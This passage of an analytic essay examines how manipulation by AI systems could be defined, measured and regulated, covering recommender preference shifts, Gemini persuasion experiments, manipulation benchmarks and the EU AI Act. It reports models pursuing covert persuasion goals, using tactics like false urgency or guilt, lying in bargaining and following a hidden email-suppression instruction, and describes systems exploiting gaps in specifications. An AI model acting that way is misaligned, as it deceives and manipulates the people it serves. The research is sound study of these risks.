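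They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how users' preferences would shift under a new recommender. They then compare the predicted shifts with a set of "safe" ones, such as natural shifts. For each item a user chooses, they measure how much more it appeals to her than it would have if her preferences had shifted safely, and they add up the differences.

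In the invented example, suppose random recommendations would have left the user's taste unchanged. Tomorrow's post gets 0.9 clicks after B but would have got 0.5 with her natural taste, so the difference is 0.4. If the company investigates any difference above 0.2, it will investigate B.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. On their measure, a recommender that maximised long-term engagement scored 35% worse than one that optimised only for the immediate response, which scored 40% worse than one penalised for moving users away from safe shifts. This shows that the measure can distinguish recommenders when we know how preferences change. It doesn't show that the lower-scoring recommenders were manipulating anybody, and simulated users can't be asked whether they object to the changes in their preferences.

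Carroll and colleagues expect their list of safe shifts to be incomplete, and they accept that the method will penalise some recommenders that cause unusual but harmless shifts. The tutor would be an example if random exercises would have raised the student's chance tomorrow only to 0.6. Exercise B would then take her 0.3 above the baseline, and the company would have to investigate the tutor even though the shift came from good teaching.

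The choice of baseline involves a value judgement too. Carroll and colleagues (2023) ask whether the absence of a recommender means random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Suppose the baseline is the competitor's recommender, which would have shifted the user's taste so that tomorrow's post got 0.8 clicks. Post B is then only 0.1 above the baseline, and the company doesn't investigate it. Natural shifts might also make someone more polarised, and calling those shifts safe treats the direction she was already moving in as acceptable.

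### Parts of a person that a system may not use

We could prevent a system from changing someone's preferences to increase its reward, without deciding what those preferences should be. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world a "delicate state" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and acting on it deliberately can easily have bad results. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Designers who can't say which beliefs a user ought to have may still be able to say that a recommender shouldn't change her beliefs to get more clicks.

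Farquhar and colleagues train the system to count only those effects on its reward that don't pass through the delicate state. When it evaluates an action, it assumes the delicate state is what it would have been under some default action. Suppose the delicate state is the user's taste and the default is showing post A. Post A then earns a reward of 1.0 and post B earns 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the system shows A. If the default were B, the rewards would be 1.4 and 1.3, and the system would still show A. The choice of default could change the decision if the effect of today's post depended on the user's taste.

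Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. The result follows from the arrows in the modified diagram, so it doesn't depend on what the user believes or ought to believe. A company could therefore prove this property of its recommender without specifying a reference deliberator or a list of good opinions.

But a system with no incentive to change people's beliefs may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also need the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be stable in this way if most people can think critically when they hear many opinions, but proving that they are is an open problem. They also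 explain that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects that their method needs to separate, so the designers would have to rely on assumptions about how users change.

The main value judgement is deciding what is delicate. Farquhar and colleagues' reasons for not specifying a reward include the moral claim that ranking the possible states might be unethical. If the tutor's designers classified the student's understanding as delicate, the tutor would set her the routine exercise. They have to decide that a tutor may use her understanding to get more correct answers, while a recommender may not use someone's political beliefs to get more clicks.

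Users could make some of these decisions themselves. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking them how they would like to change, or how much time they want to spend on a site, and asking afterwards whether they approve of what happened. They add that this would still require some value judgements, because it may be wrong to respect some of these wishes. Relying on users' wishes would also require different diagrams for different users. A person who asks a recipe site to help her enjoy vegetables wants it to change her taste, while another user may only want something for dinner.

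## What experiments with language models show about audience and setting

Researchers can test how much the audience matters by giving the same system to many people and comparing the results. Google DeepMind did this with its language model Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants. The resulting paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, reports nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United States, the United Kingdom and India).

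### One model, three domains and three countries

Participants first rated an opinion from 0 to 100. A British participant, for example, might rate her support for letting the police use live facial recognition. About a third of the participants then read six static cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five rounds with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use specific manipulative tactics. They gave another version only the goal, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

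Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment to support a fictitious campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. In finance, 588 of the people who read the cards were neutral or already preferred the fund that the cards promoted, and 99 of them (17%) moved at least halfway from their starting point to full support for it. When the model used tactics, 316 out of 644 (49%) did so. The odds were 99 to 489 with the cards and 316 to 328 with the model, so the odds ratio is 4.76.

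In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model told to use tactics and the second is for the model given only a goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion became much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Opinion changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Agreed to sign a petition or see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
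| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model had the largest advantage over the cards in finance. In health, only two of the eight ratios clearly differ from 1, and in one of those two (0.73) the model did worse than the cards.

However, these ratios depend on how well the cards worked, so the choice of baseline affects which influence looks largest, as it did with the recommender. The health cards greatly strengthened the opinions of 58% of the relevant participants, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The model that used tactics did this to 59% in health and 49% in finance. It therefore strengthened opinions more often in health, even though its odds ratio there was close to 1, but it changed people's sides more often in finance (65%, compared with 55% in health). The researchers suggest that the health cards may have been unusually effective because they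 looked like reviews from a focus group.

The results for countries are harder to interpret, because the tables give p-values for them but no effect sizes. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions on offer, even though their opinions strengthened less often. But the researchers pooled the conditions for these comparisons, so the comparisons don't show whether the model's advantage over the cards was larger in India. Some of the differences between countries may also be due to the topics, since Indian participants considered farm subsidies and the minimum wage, for example, while Americans considered Medicaid and public broadcasting.

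### Tactics and their effects

The researchers distinguish a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics) from its efficacy (how much it changes what people believe or do). To measure propensity, they had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including false urgency, false promises and appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to use tactics and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a goal.

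Although the first version used tactics more than three times as often, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. The first version did change opinions more on one measure in finance and two in health, but the researchers didn't count tactics in those domains.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of tactics and outcomes they compared. The model may also have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

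The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have been responding to persuasion, manipulation or both. This is a problem for defining manipulation as measured influence. By that definition, the two versions of the model were about equally manipulative in the policy experiments, although over 90% of the second version's responses contained none of the eight tactics. The model would also look most manipulative in finance, where the researchers suggest that chatting may have helped people engage with the technical details. Someone who moved her money because the chat helped her understand the risk would count the same as someone who moved it because the model frightened her.

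Counting tactics avoids this problem but requires deciding which tactics to count. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* stipulates that manipulating people always does some harm, because it fails to respect their ability to deliberate, and uses "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. An experiment based on this definition can't discover harmless manipulation.

The definitions of some of the eight tactics also contain norms. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, and blaming a group counts only if the blame is unfair. To apply these definitions, the judge has to decide how dangerous something is or who deserves blame. An appeal to guilt has no such condition. It only has to make people feel that they have done something wrong. The definition would therefore cover Mike telling Janice to return the money she embezzled, which Barnhill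 says isn't manipulation. Adding "undeserved" to the definition would exclude this case, but the judge would then have to decide whether Janice's guilt is deserved.

### Whether some models are more manipulative than others

A model might have a general tendency to manipulate even if how well it succeeds depends on the audience. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, looked for such a tendency in six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They ran 13,590 scenarios in six environments, where the models bargained, debated, sold products, shared a common pool of tokens, rated candidates for a committee and sorted someone's email. The models dealt with other models, a scripted buyer or a prepared inbox, and no people took part as targets.

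To compare two environments, Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. With six models this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35. If the rankings are identical, ρ is 1, and if one is the reverse of the other, ρ is −1. The average for the ten pairs among the first five environments was 0.055. A model's rank in one environment was therefore almost no guide to its rank in another.

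Six models are very few for a rank correlation (ρ). Swapping the top and bottom models in one of two identical rankings lowers ρ from 1 to −0.43. Unrelated rankings of six models would typically give a ρ about 0.45 above or below zero. The ten correlations ranged from −0.60 to no more than 0.55, so chance could easily have produced any one of them. Their average is more informative, but it rests on the same six models and can't rule out a modest general tendency.

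The environments also measure different things. In sales, the score is the share of a seller's answers that are misleading or false. In debate, it depends on whether the jurors' average belief moves by at least 10 points out of 100, which measures efficacy. In the common-pool game, the score is the share of its tokens that a model keeps, and a model could keep all of them without misleading anyone. We wouldn't expect the most selfish player to be the best debater, so the low average may reflect differences between the scores as well as in how models behave.

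The experiments give better evidence that the setting affects how often a given model manipulates. In bargaining, Zaman and colleagues counted a model as lying if it overstated its valuation by more than 10%. When they made the penalty for lying larger than any possible gain, five of the models almost stopped lying, but Llama hardly changed. In sales, incentives made little difference. Product quality mattered most, and sellers gave more misleading or false answers when honest ones would have ruined the sale.

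From the first five environments, Zaman and colleagues concluded that instructions and incentives matter most when a model can gain by misrepresenting what it will do or by acting manipulatively, while difficulty matters most when it can gain by misrepresenting facts. They tested this on a new environment, the email task, where a hidden instruction discouraged the model from passing on messages about a certain topic. They predicted beforehand that the wording of the instructions would matter more than the number of such messages, and it did. However, they tested the prediction in only one new environment, and the difference between the two groups of tasks was not statistically significant after they accounted for the small number of tasks (p = 0.106).

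### What validates the measures

A score meant to measure manipulation needs independent evidence that it does so. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as a user asking for advice about a purchase or a career. GPT-4o played the user, and another copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including emotional blackmail, false urgency and excessive flattery.

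The judge's instructions partly determine its findings. They describe "one extra empathetic sentence" as a possible case of manipulation if the model planned it as a tactic, and they tell the judge not to give zeros lightly. The judge checks for planning by reading the reasoning that the tested model wrote before each reply. That model was instructed to pursue a hidden target and given a description of the user's weaknesses, so much of its planning was likely to look strategic.

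One of the 15 strategies is hiding an aim behind a show of neutrality. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for this strategy rose, while its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell. They suggest the rise may reflect cautious wording rather than clearly harmful manipulation. If so, the judge was counting some neutral wording as manipulation.

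The judge also rated how well the simulated user resisted manipulation. Average resistance was much lower where manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89. This tells us little about how people would respond, because the same judge gave both ratings after reading the same conversation. Yue and colleagues had also told the simulated user that it had a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted its weaknesses.

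Human ratings provide a more independent check. Fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two scoring each. Their scoring habits differed so much that Yue and colleagues rescaled each annotator's scores to have the same average and spread. The rescaled human scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's scores, so either set accounts for about 21% of the variation in the other. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable, but it seems modest for a measure that might be used to decide whether a system is safe to release. They also concede that assessing covert manipulation "inherently involves subjective interpretation".

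Rescaling also removes a kind of disagreement that matters for a definition. If one annotator gives every conversation twice the score that another does, their scores correlate perfectly. But if a total above 30 counts as manipulation, they may disagree about whether a large share of the conversations are manipulative.

Google DeepMind's researchers tested their judge on examples chosen to be clear, with labels from experts on manipulation and persuasion, and it was right about 95% of the time. They then had people label a harder set of responses, most of them borderline, and the judge agreed with these labels only 57% of the time.

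The researchers also compared experts with lay people on a small sample of the hard cases. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the AI judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay people, who therefore agreed no more than they would have by chance. The researchers had chosen difficult cases and left out obvious negatives, which tends to lower alpha, so this doesn't show that people disagree about manipulation in general. But it suggests that a judge trained to match experts might not match what users mean by the word.

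Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, propose a Manipulation Coefficient, a number from 0 to 1 that doesn't need a judge to read each conversation. They compute it from text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. A program rewrites a message to make it as persuasive as possible while keeping its meaning similar and its wording natural. The coefficient comes from the size of a gradient among the embeddings, roughly how steeply a score changes as the text changes.

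To validate the coefficient, Asif and colleagues showed messages to 120 people and combined their compliance, trust and emotional reactions into an index of vulnerability. The index averaged 0.22 for neutral messages and 0.58 for messages that invoked an authority. They report the correlation between the index and the coefficient as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. Even a correlation of 0.90 would show only that the coefficient predicts how people respond, and people also respond to good advice. One of their four types of manipulation is an appeal to moral or communal benefit, which seems to cover an honest request to give blood.

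The coefficient is closer to context-free than the other measures because it comes from the text and not from any particular reader. But if it depends only on the text, the true flood warning and the hoax must get the same value, since their words are identical. A judge that knew the river level could tell them apart.

### Whether the effects vary or the concept does

These experiments suggest that the same influence has different effects in different settings. They give much weaker support to the claim that what counts as manipulation also differs between settings.

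Researchers at Google DeepMind used one definition of manipulation in all nine experiments. They found that a model's influence varied by domain, and that people's responses varied by country. These differences in effect don't show that the standard for influencing people well varies, which is the second premise of the argument against a context-free definition. Similarly, a drug can lower blood pressure more in some patients than in others, even though "blood pressure" means the same thing for all of them.

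Audience and setting matter for any definition that refers to effects, including one that uses a reference deliberator, because a result for British investors may not hold for Indian voters. A definition that refers only to tactics could avoid this problem, since whether a chatbot has invented a deadline, for example, doesn't depend on who is reading.

Disagreement between judges is more directly relevant to the concept, but it has several possible explanations. The boundary of the concept may be vague, as Ackerman thought, or judges may disagree about how much fear a danger warrants. They may also have misunderstood the instructions. Disagreement between two people about one conversation doesn't show that either would change their mind if the setting changed.

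What counts as manipulation might be different in bargaining, since many people expect hagglers to exaggerate. In one condition, Zaman and colleagues told the models that misstating their valuation was "a legitimate negotiation tactic", but still scored it as manipulation. That may be right, but their scoring rule assumed it, so the results aren't evidence for or against it.

Researchers could test this directly by asking people about pairs of stories like Barnhill's cookies, in which the influencer's method and intentions stay the same and only the setting changes. For each story, people would say separately whether the influence was manipulative, whether it was wrong and how well it would work. If the setting changed their answers about manipulation but not their other answers, that would be evidence that the concept itself is sensitive to the setting. Researchers could then try to predict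 the answers to new pairs from a rule stated in non-evaluative terms. If the rule kept predicting correctly, that would count against the third premise, that no fixed, non-evaluative description captures how the standard varies.

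## What a formal definition would leave to be specified

Even a rule that correctly predicted which influences people call manipulative would need information about each case, such as who the target was and what both sides expected. A formal definition can represent this information with parameters, as differential privacy does with ε and the privacy unit. The accounts and experiments so far suggest at least eight parameters for manipulation.

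### Eight parameters

One way to arrange them starts from the comparison with a reference deliberator. As before, p and p′ are the probabilities that the target makes a certain choice after the baseline message and after the system's message. The reference deliberator now has two probabilities as well, r and r′. We could say that a system complies if, for every target in the audience and every choice that the definition protects,

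|(p′ − p) − (r′ − r)| ≤ τ

where τ (tau) is the tolerance. The message may change the target's choice by about as much as it would change the reference deliberator's. A system that sends only the baseline message always complies, because it changes nothing.

This inequality uses five of the parameters: the audience, the baseline, the protected choices, the standard of good reasoning and the tolerance. The other three determine which breaches count as manipulation. The norms of the setting may exempt some messages. The definition may also require that too few people could find out what was influencing them, or that someone intended the effect or was careless about it.

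Each parameter calls for one or more of three kinds of choice. An empirical choice has a right answer that researchers could discover. In a conventional choice, such as which side of the road to drive on, it matters most that everyone chooses the same way. A moral choice concerns whom to protect, from what, and how strictly.

| Parameter | What someone has to specify | Kind of choice | Who could make it |
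|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Whose responses count, and how those people respond | Moral, then empirical | Legislators, then researchers |
| Baseline | What the system would otherwise have said | Mostly conventional | A regulator or standards body |
| Protected parts of the mind | Which choices, beliefs or tastes the limit covers | Moral | Users for themselves, or legislators for everyone |
| Standard of good reasoning | How the reference deliberator would respond | Partly empirical, partly moral | The targets after reflection, or a panel |
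| Norms of the setting | Which kinds of influence people there accept | Conventional, within moral limits | Participants or professional bodies |
| Threshold of awareness | How many people must be able to discover what, and how quickly | Moral, though researchers can measure the share | A regulator |
| Intent or care | What the influencer must have aimed at or neglected | Moral | Legislators and courts |
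| Tolerance | How large a difference to allow | Moral, within the limits of measurement | A regulator |

The baseline is the closest to a pure convention, but the choice of baseline can change a verdict. If the law required every hotel site to show how many rooms were left, a page with that number might become the baseline, and showing the number would then not count as influence.

Users could make some of the moral choices themselves. Someone who knows she overspends might ask a shop to protect her from offers that most customers enjoy. For beliefs and tastes, this parameter has the same function as Farquhar and colleagues' delicate state. A definition based on a cluster concept would also need weights for its features.

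### Two rooms left at this price

Suppose a hotel's website truthfully tells a visitor that there are "only two rooms left at this price". The baseline is the same page without the message, the protected choice is whether to book now, and the tolerance is 0.05. All the numbers are invented.

An ordinary buyer books with probability 0.30 without the message and 0.45 with it. The reference deliberator also starts at 0.30. She reads the message, looks up what similar rooms cost elsewhere, and moves to 0.42, because waiting now carries a real risk of paying more. The buyer's probability rises by 0.15 and hers by 0.12, a difference of 0.03, so the website complies.

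If the message were false and she could find that out, she would stay at 0.30. The difference would then be 0.15, and the website would not comply. As with the hoax flood warning, this works only if she has access to more than the message itself.

Now suppose the website uses people's browsing histories to find compulsive buyers, and shows them the same true message. One of them moves from 0.30 to 0.80. The reference deliberator still moves to 0.42, so the difference is 0.38 and the website doesn't comply. The message, baseline, standard and tolerance are the same as before, so the change of audience alone changed the verdict.

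Suppose 5% of visitors are compulsive buyers and everyone sees the message. If the definition averages over all visitors, the probability of booking rises to 0.4675. That is only 0.0475 above the reference deliberator's, which is within the limit, so the website still complies. To protect the compulsive buyers, someone has to decide that the limit applies to them separately.

The result also depends on the standard of good reasoning. A reference deliberator who had the compulsive buyer's cravings and treated them as good reasons to book might also move to 0.80, and the website would then comply. Keeping her at 0.42 assumes that such a craving is not a good reason. Many compulsive buyers would agree, at least when they aren't shopping, but the assumption is still a judgement about what people have reason to do.

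If the definition requires intent, it also matters how the buyer came to see the message. The effect on him is the same whether the website picked him out for his weakness or showed the message to everyone. A definition based only on effects covers both cases, while one that requires the website to have targeted his weakness covers only the first.

In a third setting, two people are practising negotiation. One plays a hotel manager and the other a customer, and they have agreed that either may use any true statement to put pressure on the other. The manager says the same sentence, and the customer gets flustered and moves from 0.30 to 0.80. The difference is again 0.38. But if the definition exempts moves both sides have agreed to allow, the manager isn't manipulating the customer. This verdict depends on the norms of the setting, since without the exemption the manager would fail by as much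 as the website did.

Someone who thinks that a footballer's feint is manipulation, but not wrong, would say the same about the manager and leave out the exemption. The list of parameters therefore depends partly on a disputed view of the concept. If the exemption is included, the agreement has to be genuine. Adding a sentence about negotiation to a website's terms of service wouldn't mean that its customers had agreed to be treated as players, but a carelessly written exemption might let the website claim that they had.

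### Two precedents from privacy

Differential privacy also departs from the ordinary concept of privacy. In their 2014 textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer, which leads an insurer to raise the premium of a man it knows smokes. He may feel that the study revealed something about his health. But it would have reached practically the same conclusion without his record, so by the standard of differential privacy his privacy was not breached.

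The definition protects people only from what others learn because their records are in the data. A definition that prevented anyone from learning anything about a person from a study would have ruled out most medical research. The smoker can still argue that insurers should not use such findings, but he needs a different rule for that.

A definition of manipulation could similarly be narrower than the concept. The inequality for the hotel covers only influence that exceeds what good reasoning would produce, so it excludes the flirting nurse, whose patient has good reason to take his medicine. This omission might be acceptable if users knew about it. The name "differential privacy" helps because it doesn't imply privacy in general, and "bounded excess influence" would imply less than "non-manipulation" does.

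The second precedent keeps the dependence on context. Helen Nissenbaum, one of the philosophers who proposed the hidden-influence account of manipulation, had earlier argued that privacy depends on whether information flows as a setting's norms allow. She called this contextual integrity. For example, a patient expects her doctor, but not her employer, to know her test results.

Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum turned this idea into a formal logic in 2006, in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*. Each norm refers to the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person whom the information is about, as well as to the type of information. It may also refer to what has happened already or must happen later. Positive norms allow a message, and negative norms set conditions that it must meet. In simplified form, a message is acceptable if

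(P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

The P's are the positive norms for that setting, and the N's are the negative ones. At least one positive norm must allow the message, and the message must satisfy every negative norm. For example, a positive norm might let a doctor send patients their own results, and a negative norm might stop a website from passing on a child's address unless a parent has agreed.

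The logic doesn't supply any norms, so someone has to enter them. Barth and his co-authors took examples from American laws on medical, financial and children's data, but someone in another country could enter different norms. A computer can then check a record of messages against the norms, but this check doesn't show whether the norms are good.

We could write norms for the hotel in the same form. A positive norm might allow sellers to tell buyers how many rooms are left. A negative norm might forbid them from sending this message to people they have identified as compulsive buyers, unless those people have asked for alerts.

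This works less well for other kinds of manipulation. A hospital's database can label test results, but no database has a label for undeserved guilt. If a norm forbids excessive fear, the computer must still work out how much fear is excessive, which is the judgement the norm was supposed to supply. Somebody must also decide which setting applies, and people can disagree, as Anna and Bob did.

### How European law fills in the blanks

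Legislators have already had to make many of these choices. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for telecommunications and other networks. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5 but, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, withdrew nothing already in force.

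The prohibition applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It keeps the 2023 draft's tests, which are whether the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

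The Act doesn't define any of the three kinds of technique. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) fill some of the gaps. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission calls them non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

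To define the audience, the guidelines draw on EU consumer law, which judges a commercial practice by its likely effect on the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, given social, cultural and linguistic factors. Courts must use their own judgement about how this consumer would typically react. The European Commission stresses that the test is not statistical, so nobody has to show that a practice would affect a certain percentage of consumers.

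The average consumer is therefore partly a description of the audience and partly a standard of good reasoning, because "reasonably observant" covers both how carefully people read and how carefully they should. The Court of Justice moved the test closer to how people actually reason in November 2024, when it accepted in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

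Under the AI Act, authorities should consider the average member of the group that a system targets. If the system personalises its messages too much for that test to work, they may consider a specific individual. This would help the compulsive buyer, because the average member of the group that the website targets moves to 0.80, compared with about 0.47 for the hotel's average visitor. The truth of the message would not necessarily protect the hotel, since the Court has held that accurate information may mislead people if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

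The Act leaves the baseline as whatever people would "otherwise" have decided. It requires only an effect, not intent, and the guidelines add that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it to. They exclude incidental manipulation if the provider has taken "appropriate" preventive measures, so someone still has to decide what standard of care is appropriate. The influence doesn't have to be hidden, because people may know about it and still be unable to resist.

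Under the guidelines, whether a technique is manipulative also depends on the context. An app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language is not manipulative if it is open about how it works and its users freely consent. A company that analyses its customers' emotions is persuading them if it does so openly to give them better support, but manipulating them if it does so secretly to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

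In other cases the guidelines allow the manipulation because of its results. For example, they allow a chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the long-term health benefits outweigh temporary discomfort. This reasoning answers the evaluation question rather than the identification question, and it involves weighing one effect on a person's life against another.

The word "significant" sets a further threshold. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, and how vulnerable the people affected are. One unnecessary hotel booking would probably fall short of the threshold, while a series of bookings that put someone deep in debt might meet it. Consumer law has no such threshold, so the hotel's message could breach consumer law without breaching the AI Act.

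### Criticism of the legal terms

Franklin and colleagues objected that the June 2023 draft of the Act referred repeatedly to "personality traits" without defining them, although psychologists have rival models with five or six main traits. They proposed protecting a person's whole psychological profile, including suggestibility. The final Article 5(1)(b), which prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities, instead lists age, disability and a specific social or economic situation. This list is easier to apply, but a suggestible person who fits none of its categories has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

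They preferred a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which covers cases where people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and values. The guidelines later used nearly the same three-part description.

Another criticism from Franklin and colleagues still applies. The Act refers to distorting behaviour, and they wanted it to cover preferences as well. A system might change what someone likes today and affect what she does only much later. The guidelines mention the formation of opinions and beliefs, but the prohibition still requires the influence to lead to a decision. The parameter in dispute is which parts of the mind to protect.

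Their proposal for "informed decision" shows how hard it is to define one term without relying on another. It has four elements: comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. But the Act uses informed decisions to explain which manipulative techniques it prohibits. If we need to know whether someone was manipulated before we can say whether her decision was informed, we can't use the lack of an informed decision to show that she was manipulated. The Commission avoids this circularity by requiring knowledge of the "relevant information", including the options and their risks and benefits, but someone still has to judge what is relevant.

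Cass Sunstein thinks the law can act against manipulation without a complete definition. In *Defining Manipulation*, he says there is no single definition and offers his own only as one that "captures many cases". In *Epilogue* (2025), he wants social norms to oppose manipulation generally and the law to intervene in "the most egregious cases".

This division of labour suits an approximate definition. People who disagree about whether nagging is manipulation can agree about someone who systematically makes his wife doubt her memory, so a court that hears only cases like hers seldom has to decide where the boundary lies. Judges can also consider circumstances that nobody anticipated. A proof, however, has to cover every message a system might send, including the borderline ones, and it can apply only the numbers and categories written into it.

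### Does this only hide the evaluation?

Someone could object that the inequality only hides a value judgment. It contains no word like "wrongful", but nobody can calculate r′ for the hotel without deciding how much a scarce room should matter to a buyer. Calling the inequality a formal definition could make a contested opinion look like a mathematical result.

The objection is stronger than it would be against differential privacy. Two people who disagree about which value of ε is acceptable can still agree that, for a given privacy unit and δ, a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. If they disagree about r′, they may not even agree about which of two messages is worse. Suppose one message moves buyers from 0.30 to 0.45, another moves them from 0.30 to 0.36, and the tolerance is 0.05. If r′ is 0.42, the differences are 0.03 and 0.06, so only the first message complies. If r′ is 0.35, the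 differences are 0.10 and 0.01, so only the second complies.

A company that could choose r′ freely could make any message comply by setting r′ to whatever its customers already do. Until something constrains r′, the inequality is only a template for definitions.

The reply is that the evaluation was already being made, and writing it down lets people dispute it. A critic has little to examine if a company says only that its website doesn't manipulate anyone, but if the company publishes r′ = 0.42 for a compulsive buyer, a consumer group can ask why it chose that value and show what would happen at 0.35. Two critics may also find that they agree about the standard of reasoning and disagree only about whether to protect compulsive buyers separately, so they could stop arguing about what "manipulation" means.

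This reply is convincing only if people can see and challenge the choices. A regulator could require companies to publish them before building a system, and could set r′ by asking customers under Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. Carroll and colleagues similarly recommend auditing and more democratic control of AI systems, alongside technical work on measurement. Without such arrangements, a judgement could be harder to spot in a table with thousands of values for r′ than in the word "inappropriate", which every reader can see is a judgement.

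The reply also does not help with cases that nobody has considered. If manipulation is shapeless, the specification would cover only past cases.

### What could be proved

One could still prove that a system complies with a specification, given certain assumptions, or that it never uses certain listed tactics.

A proof of the first kind gives a conditional guarantee. For the hotel, it might say that if visitors respond as the researchers estimate, and if the values of r′ are correct, then no message on the website breaks the limit. The estimates will contain errors. If they could put the difference wrong by as much as η (eta), then

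true difference ≤ measured difference + η

To guarantee a tolerance of 0.05, the hotel must keep every measured difference at or below 0.05 − η. If η is 0.03, the limit is 0.02, so the message to ordinary buyers, with a measured difference of 0.03, would no longer qualify. The guarantee would also lapse if the visitors changed, for example because a newspaper had reported that hotels invent scarcity.

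The second kind of proof can work without information about the audience. Suppose the website can show the message only through a short program that reads the number of unsold rooms from the hotel's records and shows the message if it is two. An engineer could prove by examining the program that the website never shows the message when the records contain a different number. That holds for every visitor, compulsive or not, as long as the records are right.

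But this doesn't rule out manipulation by the website, because a list of tactics doesn't include every form of manipulation. Finding a listed tactic is enough to show that a system manipulates people, but a system that uses none of them could still do so in other ways.

A one-sided definition can also err in the other direction. Suppose T is the set of influences on the list, M is the set of all manipulative influences, and N is a broader set that includes M along with some harmless influences:

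T ⊆ M ⊆ N

A proof that a system stays out of N would show that it doesn't manipulate anyone. Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion point to a set of this kind. The limit modelled on differential privacy is a cruder attempt, and it rules out the flood warning. We could use N without settling exactly where M ends, but we would have to be confident that nothing manipulative lies outside N. That is a claim about the concept of manipulation, so no proof about the software can establish it.

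Whether a system can stay out of a broad N and still be useful also depends on how much it is allowed to do. A booking site with twelve fixed messages plausibly could, but a general chatbot that discusses grief, politics and money would have to avoid so many subjects that few people would want to use it.

### Systems that exploit the gaps

A proof that a system meets a specification holds even if the system searches for ways around the specification. But a system trained to maximise bookings will tend to find whatever the specification permits, including things its authors would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

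Even with the program that reports unsold rooms, the hotel can easily get around the rule by releasing its rooms two at a time and raising the price by one euro for each new pair. It can then always truthfully say that there are "only two rooms left at this price". A reference deliberator who knew about the scheme would hardly hurry, so the inequality could detect it, while the list of tactics could do so only if someone had added this one.

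The inequality also has gaps. If it applies to the average visitor, a website can satisfy it by treating most visitors well while exploiting the rest. Suppose 10% of visitors are compulsive buyers. If everyone sees the message, the average rises to 0.485, which is 0.065 above the reference deliberator, and the website fails. But if the system shows ordinary buyers a calmer version that moves them only to 0.42, the average falls to 0.458, which is within the tolerance, even though the compulsive buyers still move to 0.80.

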